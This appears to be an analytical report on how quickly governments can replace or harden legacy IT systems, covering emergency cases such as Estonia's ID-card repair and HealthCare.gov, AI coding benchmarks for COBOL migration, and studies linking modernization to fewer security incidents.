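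The flaw affected about 800,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people. RIA and Estonian companies wrote software that let cardholders repair their cards from a home computer with a card reader, and were testing it by late September, according to RIA's *ID-cards affected by the security risk can be renewed from November* (2017). On November 2 the Estonian government (2017) decided to block the flawed cards' certificates, the electronic documents that link each public key to a person. The police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards the next night. RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) reports that people updated about 330,000 cards in the following month. Most of the rest probably belonged to people who seldom used them online.

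Estonia's repair is the only one of the four cases whose whole purpose was hardening, and choices made years earlier explain much of its speed. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) describes three of those choices. Estonia could update cards remotely. It could suspend certificates and let people renew them, while other affected countries revoked theirs. The chips also already contained more than one set of cryptographic software, so the update could switch them to a sound one. Without a second set, Estonia might have had to print hundreds of thousands of new cards.

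The 65 days also leave out part of the exposure window. An Austrian health-service provider had sent a notice about the flaw to all EU members on June 20, but it was too vague for Estonia to realize that its cards were at risk, according to *sec-certs* (2023). Counting from that notice, the window lasted 136 days, and faster repair work would not have shortened the first 71, when Estonia did not yet know about the problem.

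Once officials knew about the flaw, they accepted some risk to keep services running. RIA first said that the danger was not great enough to cancel the cards, according to EDRi's *Estonian eID article* (2017). The cards kept working for two more months, and people could use them to vote online in the approaching local elections. RIA knew of no case of anyone exploiting the flaw. The decision was reasonable while an attack was expensive and its details were secret, but it would have been harder to defend if attackers could have worked out the method themselves within days.

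RIA seems to have been slower with a flaw that got less attention. The manufacturer had generated the private keys for more than 70,000 cards outside the chip and copied them in, so someone else might have kept a copy. A researcher told RIA in February of the year before the flaw became public, according to Postimees' *New ID-card fault could have been intentional*. About 12,500 of these cards were still in use when the news came out.

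### Ukraine's move to foreign servers

In February 2022, a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's parliament changed the law so that agencies could store state data with commercial cloud companies. Over the following months, agencies copied important records to servers abroad. This protected the records from missiles and from sabotage of data centers in Ukraine, but moving software to another country doesn't fix its flaws. Most of the published figures on the speed and size of the move come from Amazon and Microsoft, which provided the servers, so this is weaker evidence of speed than the four cases above.

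The move also shows that an institution can sometimes remove its most urgent risk without understanding its old code, because copying a database is much easier than working out every rule in the programs that use it. An agency that needed to survive an attack on its data center could copy its databases elsewhere in peacetime, although it would then have to secure the copies too.

### Is any of these a true replacement?

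No government in the five cases replaced an old core system. HealthCare.gov comes closest, because in late 2013 CMS hired separate teams to build a new application form, a new login system and a new tool for comparing plans. CMS tested the form on a small scale and had it ready for the next enrollment season, about a year later, but the login system missed its planned date. The form also replaced part of a website that was only a year old, so CMS didn't have to move decades of records or rediscover forgotten rules. Oregon's overnight change of its food stamp system doesn't count either, because the new system had to be built beforehand.

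Among the projects described earlier, the fastest conversion of a large old system was the Air Force's translation of its COBOL supply system into Java, which took 34 months. At the completion rate calculated from GAO's list, agencies would finish about 12% of systems within two years of listing, so some government has very probably replaced a core system that quickly. That system was more likely a small one, like the Small Business Administration's system for controlling access to its applications, than a tax database. In the cases reviewed here, no large record system with decades of history was replaced within two years.

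### What the fast cases have in common

In each of the four dated cases, the deadline came from outside the project. Year 2000 repairs had to be finished before the date changed. British employers had to decide within weeks whether to keep paying staff who had no work. Insurance bought through HealthCare.gov had to start on January 1. In Estonia, the researchers were going to publish their method. Agencies replacing old systems usually set their own deadlines and can move them, as most of the programs in the previous section did.

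A firm deadline is not enough, however. HealthCare.gov's launch date was as firm as its repair date, and CMS met it, but the site did not work. HHS OIG found that officials had kept changing what the site had to do until well into 2013, which left too little time for building and testing. During the repair, officials cut the scope, for example by delaying an enrollment site for small businesses by a year. The fast projects all had similarly narrow tasks, such as correcting dates, paying a fixed share of wages, or switching cards to different cryptography. A replacement benefits system has to do everything the old one does, so managers can cut much less.

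The successful projects shared quick access to someone with the authority to decide, but having one person in charge only partly explains their success. HHS OIG considered the lack of clear leadership the most serious cause of the failed launch. Yet the repair had several layers of managers and advisers, and everyone the auditors interviewed about that period said the arrangement worked well. The year-2000 council's chair coordinated the agencies, while each agency head remained responsible for the repairs.

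Suspended purchasing rules explain even less. CMS hired a new main contractor without full competition, but that company started work in January 2014, after the repair had succeeded. HMRC used an existing contract. Standing contracts may therefore be more useful in an emergency than permission to skip the rules, because a new supplier has to learn the system before fixing it.

Existing records and tools made a large difference to speed. HMRC already had payroll data, and Estonia could already deliver updates remotely. HealthCare.gov checked applicants against federal records, and its quick repair helped little when those records did not match. In February 2014 the marketplace had 2.9 million mismatches between applications and official data, and it could not resolve about 2.6 million of them.

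### The emergency projects that failed

These cases are famous because they worked, so they are a poor guide to how often emergency projects succeed. Five successes could have come from six attempts or from fifty. Oregon built its own insurance marketplace to the same October 2013 deadline, but the public could never enroll entirely online, and the state switched to HealthCare.gov the following year. Britain's health service dropped its first contact-tracing app in June 2020 after a trial showed that it seldom detected iPhones. Both governments had a pressing deadline, money and political attention. The fast cases show that such speed is possible, but nobody has compiled the full list of emergency projects needed to calculate a success rate.

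The year-2000 work is much less open to this objection because the budget office tracked all the critical systems at the 24 agencies, so the 99.9% figure accounts for the late ones too. The work is the best evidence that a large government can change thousands of old programs in two or three years. However, it is a single event, and the government treated it as its top management priority.

Such efforts also exhaust staff and take them away from other work. Some of those who repaired HealthCare.gov worked 24-hour shifts, and some key staff later left the agency or moved to other programs to avoid the strain. CMS borrowed employees from its other programs, and HMRC expected to move staff from collecting taxes to pursuing furlough fraud. An agency can do this for one system for a few months, but it could not do it for every system for years.

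That limit matters for hardening, because attackers do not stop on a known date. When GAO argued in 2000 that agencies should apply the lessons of the date repairs to security, the White House budget office replied that the date problem had been much simpler because it was finite and had a fixed deadline, while security threats keep changing. GAO agreed that the date problem had been unique and finite, but maintained that strong central leadership would help with security too. Both were right. A government can use the same methods to fix one known flaw everywhere, as Estonia did with its cards, but protecting systems against flaws that nobody has found yet is permanent work, so agencies need a pace their staff can sustain.

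## What makes replacement slow, and how much of the delay can AI remove?

An agency that replaces a core system has to recover the old rules, find money, choose a supplier, write code, move data, test the result, approve it, train staff and switch the old system off. The fast cases skipped or shrank most of these stages. AI now writes code very quickly, so how much it speeds up a whole replacement depends on how much of the time goes into writing code and whether AI also shortens the other stages.

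Auditors report when programs start, slip and finish, but no published audit appears to break down a program's time by stage. The best-known general figure is a rule of thumb from *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) by Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's mainframe operating system in the 1960s. It allots a third of a software schedule to planning, a sixth to coding and half to testing. Government programs also need time for funding, purchasing and training, so coding may well take less than a sixth of their schedules.

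The British furlough scheme also suggests that programming takes up only a small part of an ordinary project's schedule. HMRC built the system in weeks instead of the usual months, before AI coding tools were useful, though the system was unusually simple.

### Recovering the rules

A team can't rebuild a benefit system until it knows what the old one does. As OpenAI notes, the documentation is often incomplete, the original developers have left, and important rules exist only in the code. The few people who remember the rules are usually busy keeping the old system running.

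Jennifer Pahlka, who helped lead California's emergency team on unemployment claims in 2020, argues in *Recoding America* (2023) that the rules are a bigger problem than the code. Laws, court decisions and agency policies pile up for decades, and hardly anyone removes the old ones. One California claims worker with 17 years on the job kept telling Pahlka's team that they were new and unsure of the answer. The colleagues who knew the rules well had been there for 25 years or more. Pahlka has also described how New Jersey's labor commissioner responded to legislators' questions about COBOL by bringing them boxes holding 7,119 pages of active unemployment regulations.

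Some of the rules that slow a project have no basis in law. Pahlka describes engineers on the Air Force's ground software for GPS satellites who built in a complicated messaging component because they believed the law required it, even though it made the system slower. The law required only that agencies plan their technology coherently. Later guidance and contracts turned one possible design into a requirement, and nobody on the project felt able to drop it.

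AI has changed this stage a good deal. Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) argues that modernization stalled for years because understanding old code cost more than rewriting it, and that AI reverses this. Anthropic sells such AI, but its argument has some independent support. LegacyCodeBench, a test from Kalmantic, measures how well AI documents 200 real COBOL programs. General-purpose models scored 86 to 90%, and scores fell by at most nine points from the simplest programs to the most complex. One of those models, Claude Sonnet 4, was already old when the results came out in January 2026.

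Suppose an AI tool reads the code of the imaginary pension office described earlier and finds a rule that subtracts $12 a month from the pension of anyone in county 17 who retired before 1983. The tool might find this in minutes, while a programmer might have needed a week. But the subtraction could come from a court settlement, a lapsed law, or a mistake. An AI that can also search the office's regulations and old memos may find the reason. If it doesn't, an official has to decide whether to keep taking the $12, and perhaps whether the office owes people forty years of back payments.

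The code also doesn't show what staff do outside the program. If clerks have always corrected a certain kind of claim by hand, even a perfect description of the program won't include that correction, so someone still has to sit with the clerks to learn about it.

### Funding and procurement

US agencies start preparing a budget about a year and a half before the fiscal year begins. An agency that decides in the spring of 2027 to replace a system would normally ask for the money in the budget that starts in October 2028. If Congress passes that budget late, the temporary budget used in the meantime usually does not allow new projects.

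The agency then has to write down what it wants, invite bids and compare them. A losing bidder can protest to GAO, which has 100 days to decide, and work on the contract usually stops in the meantime. The states' slow use of their unemployment technology grants shows how long this process can take even when funding is available.

AI can draft a request for bids, check it for contradictions and summarize the replies. *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Department of Transportation already uses AI for similar work, digesting the tens of thousands of public comments it gets on complex rules and reviewing grant applications. This shortens the reading, but the law still gives the public time to comment. Likewise, AI can help GAO's lawyers with a bid protest, but they still have to hear both sides.

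AI may save more time in procurement by making the work itself cheap. OpenAI says that Asana, which makes project management software, used its Codex coding agent to replace an outdated testing system in two weeks for about $12,000, and it describes the job as five years of engineering work. Gergely examines the claim in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers. The speedup may be well below the 130-fold that these figures suggest, because engineering work is usually counted in labor and a team of ten might have finished in six months. The job was also a rewrite of test code, where mistakes don't reach customers. Still, $12,000 is below the $15,000 that a federal manager can generally spend without asking for competing quotes. If AI turned a multimillion-dollar contract into a series of small jobs, or into work that an agency's own staff could do, much of the procurement stage would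 disappear.

### Writing the code

The pace of coding depends on the size of the old system and how tightly its parts are connected. Changes in the law slow it further, as they did with CADE at the IRS. Faster coding also reduces the amount of code to write, because a five-year rewrite has to absorb five rounds of legal changes, while a six-month rewrite might avoid them.

AI has improved most at this stage. OpenAI published two sets of tests on October 19, 2026, in *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*. Low-resource languages, such as COBOL and Fortran, are those for which models have less code and documentation to learn from. In one set, MultiLangBench, a model must build from scratch, in each of 20 languages, a database engine compatible with SQLite, a small and widely used database program. *OpenAI reports 87.4% MultiLangBench pass rate for GPT-6 Astra* (Daws, 2026)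 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 87.4% of the tests on average. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 26.8%. In COBOL alone, the score rose from 10.9% to 72.1%, according to *ChatGPT ya programa en COBOL* (Miranda, 2026).

The other test is closer to modernization. A model gets an existing COBOL application and has to rewrite it in C++, Java, Kotlin, Python or Rust without changing what it does. The graders run hidden tests and compare the outputs byte by byte, and a single difference fails the whole migration. According to Miranda, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded 86.6% of the time with little reasoning and 97.9% when it could reason for longer.

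If a benefit system consisted of 1,000 programs like those in the test, a 97.9% success rate would leave about 21 for people to fix, and an 86.6% rate would leave 134. Either rate would hugely reduce the programming, but the agency would still need tests good enough to show which programs were wrong.

*Code Migration* (2026), from the evaluation company Vals AI, reports results that look much worse at first. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 69.8% of hidden tests. Most of that score comes from 30 modern command-line programs, each of which the models had to rewrite in four other languages. Only Claude Fable 5 reproduced any of these programs exactly, in 6 of 120 attempts.

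The COBOL part, which asks for Java versions of ten programs, makes up a quarter of the overall score, so it can be worked out from the other figures:

COBOL score = 4 × overall score − 3 × command-line score.

For Claude Sonnet 5.5 this gives 4 × 69.83 − 3 × 69.8, or about 70%. It also gives about 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and more than a dozen others, even though Terra scored only 40% on the command-line programs. No model scores noticeably higher. Models of such different ability are unlikely to reach the same limit by chance. The most likely explanation is that they reproduced seven of the ten programs and got nothing for the other three, perhaps because of a fault in the tests. If that is right, Vals AI's COBOL results are close to OpenAI's. Vals AI has since replaced this version with one that has revised tests.

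| Test | Task | Score | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiLangBench | Build a database engine in 20 languages | 87.4% (GPT-6 Astra) | Average share of tests passed |
| OpenAI's COBOL migration | Rewrite COBOL applications in a newer language | 97.9% (GPT-6.1 Sol) | Share of migrations with no differences |
| Vals AI, command-line programs | Rewrite 30 programs in four other languages | 69.8% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | Average share of tests passed |
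| Vals AI, COBOL | Rewrite ten COBOL programs in Java | About 70% (many models) | Average share of tests passed |

Tests of this kind are new. In April, *Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026) introduced a benchmark for languages such as COBOL and Fortran. It pointed out that every existing major benchmark for coding agents used modern Python and JavaScript, and that none reflected work on old systems.

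The tests leave out most of what surrounds the code in an agency. The model receives a program that runs and an exact standard of success. It doesn't have to find out which of three versions is in use, move live records, or keep payments going during the change. SQLite is also among the best-documented programs in the world, unlike state benefit systems.

Writing for IBM, Thomas (2026) makes the related argument in *Lost in Translation* that translating code is different from modernizing a platform. A mainframe also provides scheduling, access control, recovery after failures and very fast transaction processing, and COBOL programs rely on all of these. IBM sells mainframes, so it gains if customers keep them, but the point is sound because a team that moves the programs to ordinary servers has to supply those services some other way.

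The Department of Transportation has reported the largest time saving in the US government. On July 16, 2026, its deputy secretary, Steven Bradbury, said that AI had cut software development from about 18 months to 18 weeks. He was talking about new applications, which, unlike replacements, have no old behavior to preserve and no decades of records to move. Bradbury called AI essential to replacing the air traffic system, but said that Congress had not approved enough money to finish by the end of President Trump's term.

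### Moving data and testing

Old records contain decades of improvised entries. A clerk who didn't know a birth date may have typed 99/99/99, and a status code may have changed its meaning in 1991. The team has to decide how to represent each oddity in the new system. Moving the data also takes time, which is why New York shut down its unemployment system for days.

AI is good at spotting such patterns and writing programs to convert them, but it can't correct a record when the facts are missing. If half a percent of an agency's 2 million records need a person to look something up, that is 10,000 records. At 20 minutes each, they would take one employee about 3,300 hours, or roughly two years. Ten employees could finish in a few months, so the work need not delay the switch unless the team discovers the problem just before it.

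Testing usually ends with parallel running, in which the agency operates the old and new systems side by side until their results match. Some rules apply only once a year, such as a pension increase each January. A team that waits for every one of these rules to take effect has to run both systems for a year, however fast the computers are.

The agency can avoid much of that wait if it has kept its old inputs, because it can then run several past years through both systems in a few days. Many agencies haven't prepared for this. *Learnings from COBOL modernization in the real world*, an account by a company that sells modernization tools, describes teams that converted all their code and then stalled because nobody had planned how to capture real data for testing. Privacy law can make such testing harder, since an agency can't simply hand tax or health records to a contractor.

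AI can generate test cases where real ones are lacking. Lingamneni (2026), in *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, runs a COBOL program and its AI-written Java version on ordinary computers, with stand-ins for the databases and other systems they normally use. AI agents then search for inputs that send the COBOL program down untested paths. When the agents can't reach a path, an analyzer identifies the condition blocking it, and they make the same change to both programs to get past it. A program that doesn't use AI compares the outputs.

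The method reached nearly every branch of two open-source programs and 91.9% of the branches in a company program that resembled one in real use. The Java code matched the COBOL in every test case that the method accepted. But the largest program had 4,114 lines, and Wisconsin's unemployment system has about 2,000 times as many. The roughly 8% of branches that no test reached may include the rare cases that a benefits office most needs to get right.

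### When can a computer check the copy?

Hobbyists who rebuild the source code of old video games can check their work without relying on human judgment. They turn their code into a program and compare it with the original game, and if every byte matches, the code is right. An AI agent can repeat this process thousands of times without help. *Decompilation on Steroids* (TechSpot, October 2026) explains that this makes the work well suited to agents. Rebuilding a game used to take teams of volunteers years. By October 2026, AI had taken over so much of the work that decomp.dev, a site where hobbyists tracked their progress, announced it was closing, as 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*.

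An agency moving a benefit system from COBOL to Java can run a similar but weaker check. The hobbyists compare the programs themselves, so their check covers everything the game could ever do. The agency can compare only what the two programs produce from the same inputs, so it can miss differences on inputs it hasn't tried.

The nightly batch run is well suited to comparing the old and new systems. The pension office can give both the same master file and the same day's changes, then compare the two payment files to find even tiny differences. COBOL normally cuts off extra decimal places where a programmer in another language might round, so two-thirds of $500.50 comes to $333.66 in one program and $333.67 in the other. A one-cent difference on each of 65 million monthly payments adds up to $650,000 a month. Tom Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test*, lists arithmetic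 precision, business logic and behavior in live use among the real tests of a migration.

Tests on a small sample of past claims can miss rare rules. If a rule affects one person in a million, a test on 100,000 claims has only about a 10% chance of including anyone it applies to, while a test on all 65 million would include about 65 such people. Agencies should therefore compare complete runs wherever they can, since the extra computing time costs little compared with a wrong pension.

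The check fails when the old answer is wrong, because an exact copy repeats the mistake. It also fails when the agency wants a different answer. For example, the IRS hopes to see accounts in real time, and a system that updates immediately will not produce the same files as one that updates overnight. Each improvement an agency adds during the move leaves less of the old system's output to check against.

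That conflicts with the advice to simplify first. The Jackpot's *What It Really Takes to Migrate COBOL, and Why DOGE Will Fail* argues that Congress should streamline the requirements before anyone migrates a large benefit system, and Pahlka's account of accumulated rules supports this. Simplifying first made more sense when people wrote all the code by hand, because each rule removed was one fewer to program. Now that AI can copy the rules with little effort, an agency in a hurry would probably do better to copy the system exactly, confirm that the copy matches, and simplify it afterward. But once the urgency has passed, nobody may get around to simplifying.

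### Approval, training and switching off

Before a US agency runs a new system, a senior official has to accept its security risks in writing. The official relies on a long file describing the system, its protections and its test results. AI can write most of that file and run many of the tests. But the official is still responsible if the system leaks tax records, so they need a reason to trust the file, especially if AI wrote both the file and the code.

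How long training takes depends on how many staff an agency has and how many it can spare while staying open. If 3,000 employees each need three days of training and the agency can spare 150 at a time, it must train them in 20 groups, which takes 60 working days, or about three months. Too little preparation can be dangerous, as the lost orders at the Department of Veterans Affairs showed. An exact copy of the old system, with the same screens, would require much less training, which is another advantage of copying first.

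The last stage often drags on because other systems still read the old system's files. The IRS, for example, can't switch off the master file until the owners of all the systems that depend on it have changed those systems. AI can help the owners write the changes, but someone still has to persuade them to make the work a priority.

The calendar also limits when an agency can switch systems, as filing season does at the IRS. If an agency has only one suitable week a year for the switch and its project is equally likely to be ready at any time, it will wait six months on average. If AI helps finish the project a year early, the switch could happen a year sooner, but finishing three months early might save nothing because the next suitable week could be the same one.

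### The Social Security plan

In March 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, was planning to move the Social Security Administration's systems off COBOL within months, according to WIRED's *DOGE Plans to Rebuild SSA Codebase in Months*. heise online's *DOGE apparently wants to replace COBOL at the US Social Security Fund* reports that DOGE apparently meant to use AI to translate the code. The agency had begun its own move in 2017 on a five-year schedule, but stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic.

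Jaquith, who had worked on government technology, predicted in *Musk's Folly* (2025) that the plan would fail, based on the poor record of similar attempts. Experts who spoke to WIRED feared that rushing would disrupt payments to more than 65 million people, and a technologist at the agency worried about undetected errors and omissions.

The Social Security Administration did not move off its old systems within months. In early 2026, its *FY27 Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act Report* described a multi-year modernization in which the agency would carry out many of its auditors' outstanding recommendations in the new systems rather than the old ones. It is unclear whether officials dropped the fast plan or absorbed it into the longer one.

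This missed timetable is weak evidence about what AI can do now. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from 2026, scored only 10.9% when it had to write a database in COBOL, and the models available in early 2025 were weaker. A team that tried the same thing today would get far better translations, but it would face the same risk to payments and need the same proof that the new system paid everyone correctly.

### How much faster could a program be?

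A formula from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, shows how far speeding up one part of a job speeds up the whole. If *p* is the share of the time that AI can affect, and AI makes that share *s* times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*).

A ten-year program would take 7.3 years if AI sped up tenfold the work that takes up 30% of that time, because seven years would stay the same and the other three would shrink to 0.3. If that work took up 80% of the time, the program would take 2.8 years, because two years would stay the same and the other eight would shrink to 0.8.

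| Share of time AI affects | Years left if AI is 3 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sixth (Brooks's figure for coding) | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.3 |
| 30% | 8.0 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 80% | 4.7 | 2.8 | 2.0 |

If AI is used for only 30% of the work in a ten-year program, replacing a tool that makes that work ten times as fast with one that makes it instant saves less than four months. Using the first tool for 80% of the work saves another four and a half years. Better coding models will therefore save little more time unless agencies also use AI in the other stages of these programs.

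The formula also lets us check the Department of Transportation's claim. Eighteen weeks is 23% of 18 months, so the work that AI sped up must have taken at least 77% of the original schedule, even if AI did it instantly. If AI did it ten times faster, the share must have been about 85%. Such a high share is plausible for a small new application that the department builds under an existing contract, but it would be surprising for a project that had to wait for a budget and a round of bids.

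AI speeds up some stages more than others. The next table divides a ten-year program into stages, with lengths and speed-ups assumed for illustration.

| Stage | Years without AI | AI for code only | AI for all technical work | Faster decisions too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering rules | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Funding and procurement | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Writing code | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
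| Moving data | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Testing and parallel running | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Approval and training | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Switching over and off | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 10.0 | 9.1 | 6.1 | 3.6 |

Even if AI is used for all the technical work, replacement still takes 6.1 years, and about two-thirds of that goes to funding, approval, training and switching to the new system. In the table, each stage starts when the previous one ends. Real teams overlap the stages, so speeding up one task saves no time if everyone is still waiting for another.

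### Will the other stages speed up?

Optimists can argue that AI already affects much more than coding. It reads old programs, traces rules back to their sources, writes tests and security files, and drafts contracts. If a new system matches the old one on years of real payments, officials also have better evidence than they usually do when approving a replacement, so they could reasonably sign sooner. Many delays also come from earlier delays, because a two-year project is less likely than a ten-year one to lose its funding or director, or to face a new law partway through. On this view, 80% is a realistic share, and a ten-year program becomes a three-year one.

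The argument against AI saving much more time is that much of the remaining delay exists because someone has to answer for the result. A legislature wants to know what it is paying for, losing bidders have a right to object, and a pensioner whose payment drops has a right to an explanation and an appeal. AI could even lengthen some of this work. Agencies may get more bids and protests if these take almost no effort to write, and a reviewer who used to check one large change a month may have to check fifty.

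Governments can, however, shorten the approval stages when they choose to, as Britain did without AI for the furlough scheme, but doing so lets through more fraud and error. AI can reduce that added fraud and error, because an agency with a good automatic check can skip some of the paperwork and still find most of its mistakes.

For an old payment system with a usable batch record, a determined agency could probably now use AI to cut a ten-year replacement to between three and six years, though reaching three would also require faster budgets and approvals. AI would save less time on a system that has to work differently from the old one, such as the real-time accounts the IRS wants. These estimates are based on tests on small programs and reports from a few officials and companies. The current models are only months old, so no government has had time to take a large record system through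 every stage of replacement with them.

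## Does replacing an old system make an institution safer?

Even a replacement finished in three years improves security only if the new system is harder to attack than the old one. People who use the modernization record to forecast hardening usually assume it is, but some officials and programmers have long believed that old systems are harder to attack.

### Two views of old systems

In 2013 Representative Darrell Issa, who chaired the House oversight committee, reportedly called COBOL systems "pretty much hack-proof" because most hackers were too young to know the language. *Security Breaches in the U.S. Federal Government* (Pang and Tanriverdi, 2017) sets out the reasons for this view, which its supporters call security by antiquity. Many old systems have few connections to outside networks. Attackers seldom know the languages and hardware, and little documentation exists to help them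 learn.

Other officials thought old systems were the bigger danger. Michael Daniel, the top White House cybersecurity adviser, said in 2015 that parts of the government's technology were "indefensible, no matter how much money and talent we put on it" (Mazmanian, 2015). Tony Scott, then the federal chief information officer, told Congress that old systems often can't use encryption or multi-factor login (McNeil, 2017, *Cobol plays major role in U.S. government breaches*). Pang and Tanriverdi add that these systems hold decades of sensitive records, that each change to the code can introduce new defects, and that attackers can intercept data in the converters that connect one old system to another.

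The best-known example is the breach that the Office of Personnel Management disclosed in 2015, in which hackers stole records on more than 22 million people. Congressional investigators found that a 30-year-old COBOL mainframe was too outdated to encrypt the personnel data. But a Homeland Security official testified that encryption would not have stopped the hackers, who had valid login details. Multi-factor login might have stopped them, and the agency could add it without replacing the mainframe. The breach also shows that an old programming language is little protection against a determined foreign government.

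A simple model from the economics of crime, which Pang and Tanriverdi use, helps to explain why. An attack is worthwhile if

*G* ≥ *C* + *p* × *F*,

where *G* is the expected gain, *C* the cost of the attack, *p* the chance of being caught and *F* the punishment. Suppose a gang could sell an agency's records for $400,000, but would have to spend $500,000 on learning how the old system works. The gang will look elsewhere. A foreign intelligence service that values the same records at $50 million will not.

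### Pang and Tanriverdi's study

Pang and Tanriverdi also tested the two views on federal data. In their final article, *Strategic Roles of IT Modernization and Cloud Migration in Reducing Cybersecurity Risks* (2022), they conclude that agencies with more legacy systems have more security incidents. Agencies that spent one percentage point more of their IT budget on modernization had 5.6% fewer incidents. Agencies that moved old systems to the cloud (computers that an outside company runs for many customers) also had fewer incidents.

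The 2017 version, which put the first figure at 5%, explains the method in detail. It covers 24 large agencies in fiscal years 2012 to 2015, which gives 96 observations. The incident counts come from the agencies' annual security reports to Congress, and the spending figures from a public federal database. The model is

ln(*I*ᵢₜ) = *βM*ᵢₜ + *γK*ᵢₜ + controls + *φ*ₜ + *ψ*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢₜ.

Here *I* is the number of incidents at agency *i* in year *t*. *M* is the percentage of IT spending over the previous five years that went to new or improved systems, and *K* is the percentage spent on the cloud that year. The terms *φ* and *ψ* are the same as in Navarrete's model, except that they cover years and agencies instead of days and states. The controls include the agency's budget, staff, age, functions, number of bureaus, and spending on IT and security. The estimate of *β* is −0.052, and 1 − exp(−0.052)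 is about 5%.

The result held up when Pang and Tanriverdi measured spending over three or seven years, left out security spending, or used a model designed for counts. But it is probably less certain than it looks. Their method for calculating the margin of error works best with many time periods, but they had only four. The model also produces some implausible results. One control measures how widely an agency's staff are spread across the country, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model implies that a 0.1 increase goes with 69% fewer incidents.

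### What the incidents were

Most of the incidents had little to do with mainframe break-ins. The table gives the average share of each main type and how the number changed when the modernization share was one point higher.

| Type of incident | Share of all incidents | Change per point |
|---|---|---|
| Mishandled paper records | 30% | 7% fewer |
| Mishandled electronic data | 22% | 7% fewer |
| Lost or stolen equipment | 19% | No clear link |
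| Malicious software | 17% | 6% fewer |
| Phishing and similar tricks | 8% | 9% fewer |

Pang and Tanriverdi take the result for paper as a sign that legacy systems make even printed information less safe. Old systems may well print more. But modernization goes with a larger drop in mishandled paper than in incidents overall, which is odd if the reason is that new systems are harder to hack. A more likely explanation is that agencies that invest in new systems are also better run. The *ψ* term removes the effect of good management only if the management stays good throughout the four years. It would not remove the effect of, for example, a new technology chief who arrives in 2013, restarts stalled projects and makes everyone take security training.

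Differences in reporting could also produce the result. Suppose an agency has 2,000 incidents a year and notices half of them. If it pays for better monitoring out of its operating budget and then notices 1,200, its reported incidents rise by 20% and its modernization share falls, although it is no less safe. New systems that keep better logs would bias the result the other way. Reporting rules also greatly affect the count. The government-wide total fell from 77,183 to 30,899 in 2016, when agencies no longer had to report incidents that did not disrupt their operations.

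Reverse causation is harder to argue, since an incident in 2014 can't change what an agency spent from 2009 to 2013. But security problems often last for years. An agency that already had them in 2010 may have moved money from new projects to emergency repairs and still had many incidents in 2014.

Pang and Tanriverdi also used a list of personal data breaches from 2005 to 2016 that an outside group, the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, compiled from news reports and other sources. This list depends less on agencies' own reporting. The researchers found no overall link between modernization spending and deliberate breaches, but these breaches were rare, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

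The counts also treat a lost phone and the theft of 22 million records as one incident each. Agencies reported 32,543 incidents in fiscal year 2021, seven of them major, according to the White House's *FISMA FY 2021 Annual Report to Congress* (2022).

The study is reasonable evidence that agencies that put more of their budgets into new systems have fewer everyday security failures. It is weak evidence about replacing a particular core system, because it measures money spent rather than systems retired and doesn't identify which systems attackers got into. Pang conceded in FedScoop's *Legacy IT makes federal agencies less secure, study says* that age might protect an individual system, but argued that a collection of old systems makes the whole organization messier and more vulnerable.

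### Breaches of newer systems

Attackers have also broken into up-to-date technology that governments use. According to HSToday, hackers hid malicious code in 2020 in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' network management product, and several federal agencies installed them. Agencies that kept Orion up to date were more exposed than those that didn't. Soon afterward, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email server. GAO's *Hacks Bring New Urgency to Moves by Congress and Agencies* (2022) lists both among the attacks that affected federal systems.

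In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read cloud email at the State and Commerce departments. Neither department could have prevented this by modernizing, because the key was Microsoft's. The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert its staff had set up for unusual mailbox access.

Nobody has compared these breaches with the number of old and new systems in use, so we can't tell from them which kind attackers get into more often. They do show that cloud systems fail differently. A cloud company can hire better security staff than most agencies and fix a flaw for all its customers at once, which should mean fewer breaches, but one stolen key can expose many customers. *Accelerating Federal Cloud Adoption for Modernization and Security*, which argues for moving faster and was published by the think tank CSIS, calls the belief that cloud use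 compromises data inaccurate. That is too dismissive after the 2023 breach, even if the average agency would be safer in the cloud. The 2017 version of Pang and Tanriverdi's study found no clear link between cloud spending and total incidents, a less encouraging result for the cloud than the final article's.

### While both systems run

Replacing an old system can make an institution less safe before making it safer. During the change, two systems hold the same records, and a connection between them carries data back and forth. Pang and Tanriverdi note that the points where data pass between systems are common weak spots.

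A long, stalled replacement can be worse for security than a quick one or none at all. As an invented example, suppose an old system averages 0.05 serious breaches a year, its replacement 0.03, and the connection between them 0.02. While both systems run, the agency can expect 0.10 breaches a year, twice as many as with the old system alone. Four years of overlap add 0.20 expected breaches. Once the old system is shut down, the new one reduces expected breaches by 0.02 a year, so the agency needs ten years to make up for the extra risk. If the overlap lasts only six months, the agency needs 15 months. If AI shortens the overlap, it removes some of this risk.

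### The Mythos tests

AI weakens the obscurity argument because attackers no longer need to know COBOL. General-purpose models can already explain old programs well, as the LegacyCodeBench results showed. If AI cuts the gang's cost of learning the system from $500,000 to $50,000, records worth $400,000 become an attractive target. Isolation still helps, because even with a model that understands the pension office's code perfectly, attackers need a way to reach the mainframe and usually a copy of the code.

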